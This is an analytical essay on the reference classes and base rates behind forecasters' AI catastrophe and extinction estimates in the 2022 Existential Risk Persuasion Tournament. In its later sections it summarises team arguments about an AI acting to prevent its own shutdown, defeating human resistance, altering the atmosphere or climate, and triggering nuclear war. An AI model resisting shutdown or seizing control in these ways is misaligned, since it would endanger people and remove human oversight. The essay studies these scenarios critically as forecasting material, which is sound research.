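# Reference classes in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's forecasts of AI catastrophe

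## The 2022 tournament and what a reference class is

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a forecasting exercise about threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, ran it from June to October 2022. FRI asked 89 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, to debate 80 experts on the risks. It offered both groups money for good forecasts and arguments.

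The two groups' final forecasts on AI were far apart. The table gives each group's medians, as reported by Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI. Catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. Extinction includes any fall in world population below 5,000.

| Outcome caused by AI | Forecasters | n | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
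| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The size of the gap between experts and superforecasters depends on the date and on whether it is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. The experts' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters'. By 2100 it is only about eight times as high, but the difference has grown from almost nothing to 2.6 percentage points. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100 is about five times the 0.074% they gave to extinction through nuclear war, and nearly ninety times the 0.0043% they gave to asteroids and other causes outside human control. For catastrophe, however, they rated nuclear weapons the greater risk,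 at 4% by 2100, almost double their figure for AI.

One possible explanation is that the two groups compared AI with different things in the past. To judge whether this is right, it helps to know who the forecasters were, what FRI asked them to do and what they wrote.

### Who took part

The label "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteers that Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in a forecasting contest for IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project gave the label to the top 2% of its predictors each year. These predictors earned it on questions that resolved within a year or two, such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be, and nobody has a comparable record on questions about 2100.

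The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited the experts more loosely. Ezra Karger, its research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that FRI wrote to academic labs, companies and think tanks and asked its contacts to spread the word. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided who counted as an expert and on which subjects. Karger calls the result a convenience sample because it consists of experts who were willing to give four months to the project, and they may not resemble AI researchers at large. Commenters on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* note, quoting the full report, that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people take extinction risk from AI seriously.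 They add that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

(Hadshar's text prints the group sizes the other way round, as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Since 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, that must be a slip.)

### Four stages and 59 questions

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes the tournament's stages. In the first, participants forecast alone. In the second, FRI formed separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and each team discussed the questions internally. The expert teams mixed fields, so an AI specialist might debate specialists in pathogens or nuclear weapons. In the third, FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and in the fourth, every team read other teams' forecasts and arguments. Participants made individual forecasts throughout and could revise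 them at each stage. They communicated in writing on an online platform, and few changed their minds.

Clancy counts 59 questions in the tournament, while *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) later look at the short-run results, counts 172. The most likely reason is that the larger figure treats each target year as a separate question, since 59 questions with about three dates each would come to roughly 172. Everyone had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction, and FRI gave each participant a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost.

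FRI rewarded both persuasion and accuracy. For persuasion, teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped them most, and the winners received cash prizes. For accuracy, FRI set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which people earn most on average by stating what they really believe. Such bonuses don't work for forecasts about 2100, because ten dollars in 78 years is too distant to motivate anyone.

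### Reciprocal scoring

For the distant questions, FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. Each participant gave three numbers: their own probability, their guess at the superforecasters' median, and their guess at the experts' median. Suppose the superforecasters' median for some risk is 0.4% and the experts' median is 3%. Forecaster A guessed 0.5% and 4%, missing by 0.1 and 1 percentage points. Forecaster B guessed 2% and 10%, missing by 1.6 and 7 percentage points. A scores better, regardless of either forecaster's own probability for the risk.

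*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), a plan that predates the tournament, uses game theory to explain why predicting other forecasters' answers should tell anyone about the risk itself. Highly accurate forecasters work on separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median. If the teams can't coordinate, the best way for each to predict what the other will conclude is to study the question carefully itself. This only works if the people being predicted are careful too, since someone predicting a random passer-by's answer would do well to say 50% and stop thinking. It also requires rules that prevent collusion and lazy guessing, because a game in which everybody picks the same obvious number is also stable.

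Reciprocal scoring has some experimental support. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a test with 1,500 members of the public, split into three groups of 500. One group forecast without any reward, one earned money for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, and one earned money for matching superforecasters' forecasts. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one. But those were short-run questions with answers that the researchers could check. On a question about 2100, if everyone in the group being predicted makes the same mistake, a forecaster who predicts that mistake still gets full marks. Familiarity with the group also helps. The superforecasters' advantage at reciprocal scoring came from predicting other superforecasters, a small circle of people who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The finding that the best reciprocal scorers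 gave lower risks may therefore partly reflect that familiarity.

Hadshar describes the long-run forecasts as incentivized, but according to Karger, the payment depended on participants' two guesses about other people. FRI's report mostly uses the first number, the participant's own belief. So the medians for 2050 and 2100 in the table reflect considered opinions that participants were paid nothing extra for getting right.

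### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the case at hand. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set, per case or per year. Forecasters take the outside view when they predict from the base rate, and the inside view when they reason from the particular causes in the current case.

Suppose a town wants to know the chance that its old earth dam will fail in the next ten years. (All the figures here are invented.) An engineer who measures seepage and checks the spillway is taking the inside view. A clerk takes the outside view by checking records of other dams, and finds that of 1,000 earth dams in the country, 20 failed in the past decade, a base rate of 2%. The clerk then looks at the 40 dams, of various types, built by the same contractor. Four of them failed in the same decade, a base rate of 10%.

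The dam belongs to both classes, and both are reasonable. The reference class problem is that any case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the record alone isn't enough to choose between them. A narrower class, such as earth dams built by this contractor, has more similar cases but fewer of them. There may be only three, which is too few to support a rate. To choose between 2% and 10%, the clerk has to ask whether dams fail because of what they are made of or because of who made them. That is a question about causes, so choosing a class involves some inside view.

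The problem is much worse for AI, because no past case is a close match. A forecaster might look to species that went extinct, to earlier technologies that people feared, or to the long record of predictions about AI, and these differ from one another far more than two classes of dams do. The advice to use the outside view therefore favors neither side until someone has picked the class.

The tournament offers a hint that forecasters who share a base rate make similar forecasts. Experts and superforecasters both put the probability of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Karger attributes this agreement to the base rate being easiest to estimate in this domain, since there are millions of years of data on impacts. *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, makes a broader point that the groups agreed wherever there was clear past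 data, including on global warming, and split over things that had never happened. This pattern is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that reference classes explain the split. Asteroids also differ from AI in other ways, such as that nobody expects their behavior to change over the century.

Karger also uses "reference classes" to mean known small probabilities that survey respondents can compare with their own estimates. In a separate survey of the public, FRI first asked for the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 and got a median of 2%. It then showed the same people eight or ten known small probabilities, such as the chance of death by lightning (about one in 300,000), and the median fell to one in 30 million. These figures help people judge the size of small probabilities, but they aren't evidence about what AI resembles. The drop is also hard to interpret, because when the researchers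 removed the lowest figures from the list, several respondents picked the lowest one left. As of 2024 FRI hadn't tried this on experts or superforecasters, so it's unclear how much the wording of the questions affected the tournament's forecasts.

### When the event has never happened

Humans have never gone extinct, so the base rate of human extinction is zero, which is not a sensible forecast. The standard fix is the rule of succession. It assumes that the event has some fixed chance r of happening each year, independently of other years, and that before looking at the record, every value of r between 0 and 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior).

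The chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of r, that comes to 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m quiet years is, in the same way, 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m years stay quiet, given that the first n did: (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). What remains is the chance of at least one event in the next m years:

m / (n + m + 1)

If the dam has stood for 60 years and we treat it as its own reference class, the chance that it fails in the next ten years is 10/71, or about 14%. That is higher than either of the clerk's figures, which is a reason to doubt it. The estimate is high because the formula's prior, with no record at all, gives a one-half chance of failure in the coming year, and 60 years without a failure only partly offset that. After 6,000 years without a failure, the estimate would be 10/6,011, or under 0.2%.

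The formula's result therefore depends mostly on its starting assumption when the record is short compared with the period ahead, and almost entirely on the record's length when the record is long. Either way, the forecaster has to decide when to start counting. The rule also assumes that the yearly chance is constant, which people who worry about a new technology deny.

### What the written record can show

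Participants wrote more than five million words, but most of what is known about their use of reference classes comes from the team rationales, in which each team summarized its members' arguments for higher and lower forecasts, and from FRI's summaries of those rationales. Hadshar sorts the AI arguments under six questions, such as whether advanced AI would be misaligned and whether humans would hand it control of critical systems. Most of the entries are inside-view arguments about mechanisms, such as that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically, or that an AI might act first to prevent its own shutdown. A few rely on track records, citing the poor accuracy of past forecasts of advanced AI as a reason for lower probabilities, and recent progress that outran predictions as a reason for higher ones.

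This material is good evidence that somebody made an argument, but weak evidence of how much the argument mattered. Hadshar's summary doesn't count how often participants cited each class, so readers can't tell a comparison that one person made once from one that came up in every team. Karger also warns that the summaries were filtered through the researchers and assistants who read the discussions. One participant who commented on FRI's announcement recalled that most people's raw notes seemed hastily written, and that feedback often took more than a week, by which time the participant had forgotten the details.

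When a rationale cites a reference class, readers can't tell whether the forecaster derived the number from the class or chose the number first. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, think the results are consistent with forecasters looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. If so, some of the reference classes in the rationales were justifications for numbers the forecasters already had. The voting prizes also encouraged such justifications, because they rewarded explanations that teammates found useful, whether or not those explanations had shaped the writer's forecast.

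Later accounts by participants fill in some of this. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most of the others, wrote that he seemed to know as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. But the participants who wrote accounts are self-selected, and each saw only part of the tournament.

Who made each argument is the hardest thing to recover from the rationales. They group arguments by whether they support lower or higher risk, and from the third stage onward the teams included both superforecasters and experts. Superforecasters gave lower forecasts on the whole, so an argument for low risk will often have come from one of them. But that is an inference from the medians, and an AI expert who thought the danger was small could have made the same argument.

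## Past extinctions, mass deaths and the survival of scattered populations

Some members of team 341, one of the mixed teams of superforecasters and experts, cited a base rate when arguing that AI was very unlikely to kill nearly everyone. They said the logistics would be daunting and the event would be improbable on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". They made a similar argument about AI killing 10% of people. The passages Hadshar quotes include no number or list of past cases, so it is unclear which base rate these members meant.

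They may have meant humanity's own record of survival, or the record of disasters that killed a large share of the people then alive. Other teams relied on a third comparison, with populations so scattered that hardly anything could reach all of them. But some people who favored low forecasts doubted that a base rate existed. Team 339 argued that forecasters tend to underrate defenses against AI, and it described the scenarios as highly uncertain and "without a base rate".

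Linking these arguments to superforecasters is again an inference from the fact that they all support lower forecasts. In its rationale, Team 341 credits its AI expert with an argument for higher risk but doesn't say who raised the base rate.

### Three hundred thousand years of survival

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, give two dates for early fossils of modern humans: about 195,000 years ago for bones from Ethiopia, and about 315,000 years ago for a find from Morocco whose skull may be more primitive. With a round figure of 300,000 years, the rule of succession gives this chance of extinction in the 78 years from 2022 to 2100:

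78 / (300,000 + 78 + 1) ≈ 0.026%

This figure is an illustration, not a team's calculation. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI is about 15 times higher than that, and the AI experts' median of 3% is about 115 times higher. A forecaster who started from the survival record and ended at either median must have added more than 90% of the final number for other reasons.

The forecasts for earlier dates are more informative. The next table compares the same calculation with the median forecasts for extinction, including the superforecasters' median for causes outside human control.

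| By | Survival record, 300,000 years | Superforecasters, natural causes | Superforecasters, AI | AI experts, AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.0027% | 0.0004% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.0093% | 0.0014% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 0.026% | 0.0043% | 0.38% | 3% |

If the yearly chance is small and constant, the risk grows in proportion to the number of years, so the figure for 2100 should be about ten times the figure for 2030. The superforecasters' medians for natural causes fit this pattern almost exactly, with all three equivalent to roughly 1 in 2 million per year. The rule of succession gives about the same rate if the count starts with the genus *Homo*, some 2 million years ago. Forecasts made from a base rate would look like this, though the match doesn't prove that anyone did the calculation.

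The superforecasters' medians for AI are very different. They rise 3,800-fold between 2030 and 2100, starting below what the survival record implies and ending far above it. No constant yearly rate, from any reference class, could produce that rise. The experts' medians rise 150-fold, most steeply before 2050. A group's medians at three dates needn't match any one member's reasoning, but the most likely explanation is that people in both groups were thinking about when dangerous AI might arrive, which is inside-view reasoning.

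Engineers face the same problem with equipment that has never failed. In *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, Breitung and Maes start from a 2013 dispute over whether Canadian gas pipeline joints with no reported failures were absolutely safe. They compare the common methods and favor Bayesian estimation, which includes the rule of succession.

A speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) described a case where such an estimate proved fairly accurate. Before any two airliners had collided in mid-air, a simple Bayesian model put the annual chance of a collision at about 14%. Between 1955 and 2015 there were 11 collisions with more than 100 deaths each, or about 18% a year. But one success recalled afterwards is a weak test of a method, and air traffic changed a great deal in the meantime.

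A harder problem is that the survival record may not apply to AI. The rule assumes a constant yearly chance of extinction, which makes sense only if the hazards we face now also existed in the past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that one strength of the record is that it covers natural hazards nobody has identified yet, as well as asteroids and volcanoes, but it can't cover a hazard that didn't exist. If the count starts instead with AI research in the 1950s, about 70 years before the tournament, the formula gives 78/149, or 52%. So short a record contains very little information, and that number is no more believable than the one for the 60-year-old dam.

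A looser version of the skeptics' argument is that nothing like this has ever happened. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a follow-up study from 2023 in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, argued for eight weeks. One reader commented that the skeptics had the easier task. They can point out that nobody has built AGI, no technology capable of killing over a million people has been cheap and easy to copy, and no supply chain runs entirely without people, while the worried group has to explain why this will change.

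But the skeptics' median probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the worried group's 88%. If that happens, humanity's survival up to that point is poor evidence that it will survive afterward.

### Upper bounds on natural extinction

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the survival record more cautiously. They don't estimate the chance of extinction from it. They ask which chances are too high to fit with humans still being here. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving for t years is:

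e^(−μt)

At an extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 per year, humans would have had only a 10% chance of surviving 200,000 years. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been about one in a million. The paper therefore treats the first rate as a likely upper bound and the second as an almost certain one. Longer survival records give tighter bounds. The table converts the yearly bounds into the chance of extinction over 78 years, which the paper does not do.

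| Record | Likely bound, per year | Over 78 years | Near-certain bound, per year | Over 78 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200,000 years (Ethiopian fossils) | 1 in 87,000 | 0.09% | 1 in 14,000 | 0.54% |
| 315,000 years (Moroccan fossils) | 1 in 137,000 | 0.06% | 1 in 23,000 | 0.34% |
| 2 million years (genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 0.009% | 1 in 140,000 | 0.05% |

These are upper bounds, so the true rate could be much lower. The superforecasters, the less worried of the two groups, put the risk from AI at 0.38%, which is higher than even the near-certain upper bound for all natural causes combined, based on the Moroccan fossils.

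Forecasts of human extinction can be checked against the extinction rates of other species. Over 99% of all species that ever lived are extinct, but that figure covers each species' whole existence, and the annual rates are tiny. The highest median estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which gives a species about a 0.014% chance of extinction over 78 years. Human-like species typically lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 million years.

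One natural hazard occurs more often than the bounds. Volcanic eruptions that throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometers of material happen once every 17,000 years, by a recent estimate, but they don't seem to threaten extinction. The most severe eruption of the past 2 million years came 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found evidence that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

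The paper states that its bounds apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, and it lists AGI among the future dangers that people shouldn't be quick to dismiss. It also shows how to handle a natural risk that modern life makes worse. A claim that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction implies that modern conditions have multiplied the risk at least 14-fold on the loosest bound, and at least 870-fold on the tightest. This reasoning works for disease because there is an old, natural risk to multiply, but there is no such risk for AI.

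### Whether survivors can trust their own record

A well-known objection to all of this is that only survivors can look back, so people will find an unbroken record of survival however dangerous the past was. If intelligent life takes a very long time to develop the ability to study its own history, a long record may show only that our ancestors were lucky.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test the objection with four models of how long a species takes to become capable of studying its past. In the simplest model, the ability appears by chance at a constant rate, as a single mutation for language might. They find the bias is limited. Even if the ability would normally take billions of years to appear, the likely bound changes only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, and the near-certain bound changes even less.

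If a species faces a high extinction rate, it will probably study its history only if it gains that ability early. Suppose a species typically dies out after 1,000 years, and the ability to study history typically takes a million years to appear. Nearly all such species die out before they gain the ability. The few that gain it do so after about 1,000 years on average, so they find a record of about 1,000 years. Humans find a record of 200,000 years or more, which is still strong evidence against such a high rate.

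The argument fails if the ability always takes a fixed time to develop. If that time is 200,000 years, everyone who looks back finds at least 200,000 years of survival, so that part of the record is worthless as evidence. Two of the other models give nearly the same result when their settings make it almost impossible for the ability to develop early.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. If the extinction rate were 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years would be about 1 in 485 million. They give 1 in 200 million, which slightly understates their case. Someone who accepts that humans were that lucky to survive has little reason to rule out the smaller luck of developing early. They also cite evidence of artwork and advanced tools in Africa up to 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe and western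 Asia. That suggests the timing of human development wasn't fixed, although making art requires far less knowledge than dating fossils.

Their reply seems right for natural hazards. Observer selection is a minor problem for the survival record and matters far less than the mismatch between natural hazards and AI. Even if correcting for observer selection doubled the 0.026%, the superforecasters' forecast for AI would still be about seven times as high.

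### Plagues and conquests

Observer selection is hardly a problem for disasters that killed many people but left survivors to record them, but it is difficult to decide which of these disasters count. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that the Black Death and Genghis Khan's conquests each killed about 20% of the world's population, but cites no source for the figures. Both took a few decades, and the post expresses doubt that any event in recorded history would meet the tournament's definition of catastrophe, which is the death of more than 10% of humans within five years.

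If 20% of people died at an even pace over 20 years, only 5% would have died in any five-year period. With that death toll, the Black Death qualifies only if more than half of the deaths fell within five years. A forecaster can't tell from the 20% figure alone whether they did, though historians may be able to say.

The rule of succession extends to records with events in them. If one event occurred in n years, the same starting assumption gives this chance of at least one more in the next m years:

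1 − n(n + 1) / ((n + m)(n + m + 1))

If one event occurred in the past 1,000 years, the probability of at least one more in the next 78 years is 1 − (1,000 × 1,001) / (1,078 × 1,079), or 13.9%. The next table repeats the calculation for two periods and three ways of counting. It is again an illustration, and no team produced it.

| Period | Nothing qualifies | Only the Black Death qualifies | Both events qualify |
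| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past 1,000 years | 7.2% | 13.9% | 20.2% |
| Past 5,000 years | 1.5% | 3.0% | 4.5% |

The results range from 1.5% to 20.2%, and this 13-fold difference comes entirely from choices about the period and the definition. The 5,000-year figures depend on the assumption that no other disaster qualified during centuries with very poor population records. The 1,000-year figures come from a period that happens to include both events.

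These are chances of a catastrophe from any cause, so they should be compared with the tournament's forecasts for total catastrophe by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 9%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts' was 20%. Both fall within the range for the past 1,000 years, so a superforecaster and an expert could have used the same history to defend their groups' figures, disagreeing only about whether medieval disasters met the five-year test. There's no evidence that anyone did this, but the possibility shows that this class does little to constrain a forecast.

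The history of plagues and conquests constrains forecasts about AI even less, because AI caused none of these disasters. The superforecasters put the probability of catastrophe from AI at 2.13%, a little under a quarter of their total for all causes. That history gives no reason to prefer a quarter to a tenth or a half, so forecasters had to base AI's share on something else.

Forecasters had a plentiful historical record to draw on for the tournament's question about natural plagues. Astral Codex Ten estimates from past plagues that the base rate was about 25% per century, or 20% by 2100. The experts forecast 8% and the superforecasters 4%. Astral Codex Ten considers both forecasts reasonable, given that medicine is better now than in most of the centuries on record. The two groups still differed by a factor of two, but this was much less than the eightfold gap between their forecasts of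 extinction from AI.

Mass deaths are also a poor guide to extinction. A world of about 8 billion people would need 65 Black Deaths in a row, each killing 20% of those left and with no recovery in between, to fall below 5,000. No event in this reference class came close to that, and several teams thought no event could, because people live in too many places.

### Deserts, islands and uncontacted tribes

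Team 344, as quoted by Hadshar, said that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples, who need nothing from the rest of the world, number about 10,000. Team 338 argued that nuclear or biological attacks on cities would leave isolated groups that became increasingly hard to eradicate. Team 337 added that an AI would have 78 years or less to kill some 8 billion ingenious and adaptable people.

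The argument these teams had in common goes roughly like this:

1. To cause extinction, an AI would have to kill almost everyone, including people in remote places.
2. The more remote the survivors, the more it costs to find and kill them, and the less the AI gains by it.
3. An AI would be unlikely to keep paying that cost until fewer than 5,000 people were left.

The first premise is nearly true by definition. The review article *Extinction of the human species* likewise says that for any catastrophe to cause extinction, it would have to eliminate virtually all humans across a wide range of environments, and people would have to fail to respond adequately. But it describes the survivors as "unable to sustain themselves or reproduce", so a disaster could cause extinction without killing everyone directly. For the tournament's purposes, the extinction would have to happen by 2100.

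Some biological evidence supports the idea that scattered populations survive. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list a large geographic range, a large population and a varied diet as traits that protect a species from extinction, and humans have all three. But humans also have large bodies and long generations, which are sometimes associated with higher risk.

The tournament counted any population below 5,000 as extinction, so some versions of the argument claim too much. Team 342 wrote that a single uncontacted tribe, if it isolated itself fully, would be enough for humanity to survive the worst bioweapons. That may be true in the ordinary sense of survival, but on team 344's figure, 5,000 is half of all the uncontacted people in the world. It is only 0.25% of the two million people in the Sahara. However, team 344 claimed self-sufficiency only for the tribes, and people in the desert who depend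 on outside supplies could die after a collapse elsewhere even if nobody attacked them.

How much isolation helps also depends on the cause of death. A disease that spreads from person to person may never reach an isolated island, but a change in the atmosphere would reach it about as easily as anywhere else.

Being scattered probably helped humans survive for 300,000 years, so a forecaster who starts from the survival record and then lowers the estimate because people live in remote places is counting the same evidence twice. The second premise, about costs, can still justify a low forecast, but it is an argument about mechanisms and should be judged as one.

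### Raccoons and side effects

Team 343 argued that an AGI that attacked humanity would attack its rivals, and that most people in remote places aren't rivals. The team compared them to raccoons, which an AGI would have no reason to exterminate because they pose little or no threat to it. The team said an AGI would also leave alone people living tribal lives in places like Papua New Guinea, and that there are easily more than 5,000 of them. Team 339 thought that even a "paperclip maximizer", a thought-experiment AI that turns everything it can into paperclips, would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for people to use as raw material.

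This is a good reply to stories in which an AI kills everyone in self-defense, because such an AI has a reason to stop once nobody left alive can switch it off. The argument is much weaker against predictions of catastrophe, since killing only the AI's rivals could mean killing far more than 10% of people. This is consistent with both groups' much lower forecasts for extinction than for catastrophe. The argument also gives no reason to doubt that people could survive but permanently lose control of their future, as a commenter on Hadshar observed. The tournament had no question about that outcome.

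The argument's weak point is its assumption that an AI would kill only the people it meant to kill. Humans don't intend to exterminate most of the species they threaten, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that human activity is dramatically increasing extinction rates for many of them. Team 343 chose a surviving species, raccoons, which is an unusually favorable example because raccoons eat almost anything and live comfortably in cities. Flightless birds on remote islands posed no threat to humans either, and many of those species are extinct. Across all animals that pose no threat to humans, the base rate of extinction is well above zero.

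Several teams described how extinction could come as a side effect. Team 338 imagined an AI that lowered the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. Some members of team 341 thought an AI might convert all available matter into computing power. Team 342 mentioned rival AGIs fighting over the future and wiping out humans in the process. Team 343, in the same rationale that mentioned raccoons, suggested that an AGI might cool the planet to suit its servers until humans and most wildlife couldn't live on it. According to Hadshar, the team's rationale mistakenly listed this as an argument for lower forecasts.

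In these scenarios, neither living somewhere remote nor being harmless would protect people. But these are also the least developed arguments for extinction. None of the passages includes an estimate of how long it would take to change the atmosphere or how much industry it would need. People already live in the Arctic, so to kill everyone an AI would probably have to cool the planet much further than its computers required. Team 337 asked why an AGI would confine itself to the Earth's resources when there are far more in space. That is a fair question about the distant future, but it is a weaker objection if the AI starts out on Earth and finds the resources here easier to use first.

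The most effective reply to the side-effect scenarios is that people would notice an AI removing the oxygen from the air and would try to stop it. The AI could change the planet on that scale only if it had already defeated them or made them unable to respond. In these scenarios it wouldn't have to hunt down every last tribe, but it would still have to defeat everyone else.

### Fighting back

Team 336 thought people would put up a serious fight. An AGI would have to gain control of mines, chip supply chains and robot factories before it could kill everyone, and humans would probably try to destroy those in the meantime. The team pointed out that the US has forces all over the world, underwater and to a limited extent in space, and that Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan have serious capabilities too. Team 342 expected AI to help with defense as well. It might speed up work on countermeasures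 to bioweapons, for example, though the team admitted that producing vaccines at scale takes time and that anti-drone weapons lag years behind drones.

Unlike with an asteroid, people could also resist an AI by negotiating with it or sabotaging it, but the AI might change its plans when they built shelters. Astral Codex Ten suggests that participants may have given AI the highest chance of causing literal extinction because it could deliberately hunt down survivors. The superforecasters' medians are consistent with that explanation, since they rated nuclear weapons as more likely than AI to kill 10% of people but much less likely to kill nearly everyone.

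Worried teams answered the logistics argument by appealing to new capabilities. Team 338 wrote that an AGI would be able to develop technologies nobody has thought of yet. Team 341 gave the example of self-replicating nanobots, while acknowledging that Eric Drexler, who first raised the idea, has since walked back his concerns. If machines can copy themselves, reaching another island no longer takes much more effort than reaching the previous one, and the second premise of the logistics argument fails.

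Team 343 was unimpressed by the specific proposals, saying it was unclear how anyone would manufacture and deploy such machines at the scale needed to kill even 10% of people. It added that a new pathogen would take a lot of laboratory work as well as intelligence, and possibly the cooperation of its intended victims. These objections are strong against any weapon that someone can describe today, but weaker against unknown ones. The possibility of unknown weapons is a reason to distrust a forecast of nearly zero, but it doesn't by itself justify a forecast of 3%, because it gives no idea of how likely such weapons are.

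Rosenberg and colleagues report that one of the main disagreements between the two sides in FRI's follow-up study was whether killing everyone would stay difficult. The study's participants were a small group chosen because they disagreed, so they may not represent the tournament's forecasters. Still, the study provides better evidence than the rationales do that the logistics argument affected people's forecasts.

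Much of that disagreement depends on speed. The armies in Team 336's argument would need time to notice what an AI was doing and enough control of their weapons to act. Team 338 warned that humans might not react quickly enough to an AGI that suddenly got out of control. The skeptics in the follow-up study tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and human armies would have the best chance against a slow build-up of mines and robot factories.

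## Nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies

Several teams compared AI to nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or nanotechnology, in arguments for both higher and lower forecasts. Some forecasters expected governments to handle AI as carelessly as other new weapons. Others expected laws, safeguards and defenses to catch up with the danger. Some who argued for higher forecasts also named armies as the most likely users of a dangerous AI.

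Most of these passages describe ways AI could cause harm through an older technology, such as by launching missiles. Because they mention nuclear weapons, they are easy to confuse with reference-class arguments, which would put AI in a class with nuclear weapons and look at how the other members turned out.

### Armies and launch systems

Hadshar quotes a member of team 337 who thought the chance of AI leading to nuclear war was increasing. The forecaster argued that militaries tend to adopt new technologies, overrate their own abilities and often fail to understand what they have adopted. This argument generalizes from a class of past cases, but the quoted passage includes no specific cases or rate.

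Team 338 wrote that militaries want to respond faster to a suspected nuclear attack, so they may build AGI into the decision, wrongly believing that it is less likely than a person to launch by mistake. Team 341 imagined a military computer virus called "Stuxnet II", after a real cyberweapon, that passes a test of its ability to start a nuclear war and then decides to prove itself by starting a real one on May 1, when military parades provide cover. These details make the story vivid but less likely, because all of them would have to happen.

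Team 338's rationale also includes an argument for lower forecasts, that a human will always be kept in the loop. The members of team 341 with lower forecasts didn't expect anyone to give an AI sole discretion over nuclear weapons. Team 344 saw no reason to give an AI any access to them. It argued that faster decisions would bring no benefit because nuclear warfare has built-in delays, and that a misread sensor could start a war.

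"No benefit" seems too strong. A government that fears losing its weapons to a first strike has a reason to want faster decisions. Keeping a human in the loop may also offer less protection than people expect if that person has only minutes to check a machine's recommendation.

Team 340 pointed out that narrow AI, which is limited to particular tasks, could also be dangerous if people used it in war, with nuclear material or pathogens, or in critical systems such as energy and food supply. In these cases, AI would increase a risk that already exists. If AI raised the superforecasters' 4% chance of nuclear catastrophe by a quarter, it would add one percentage point. That is nearly half of the 2.13% chance they gave to catastrophe from AI, though the added risk would count toward that figure only if such a war were attributed to AI.

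### Pathogens and nanotechnology

According to team 336, many forecasters mentioned a "super pathogen" that an AI might develop or release, by accident or on purpose. Karger described a related worry to Rodriguez and Harris. In FRI's follow-up study, the group worried about AI said a long war between major powers would change their forecasts substantially. Karger suggested that such a war might prompt a new Manhattan Project to improve AI, and that better AI might make biological attacks easier. This comparison uses nuclear history as a guide to how fast governments can build something in wartime, rather than how often the result ends in disaster.

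Team 341 argued for higher forecasts by citing Drexler's "grey goo" warning about self-replicating nanobots and asking what would prevent an AGI from building nanobots that mutate and cause a mass extinction. Drexler later retreated from the warning, which seems to help the skeptics, but whether it weakens the team's scenario depends on his reasons, which the quoted passage doesn't give. An AGI might still build such machines if he came to doubt only that people would, but his retreat counts against the scenario if he came to doubt that they would work.

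### Whether defenses and regulation catch up

The optimists in team 337 expected regulation and control to develop if AI became a risk, while the pessimists didn't think regulation was possible. One member of team 341 hoped that the countries where most AGI researchers want to live would pass laws steering those researchers toward safer work. Members of team 339 thought the current interest in AI safety might lead to breakthroughs. Team 342 noted that AI might make a nuclear first strike easier or harder, or barely affect deterrence.

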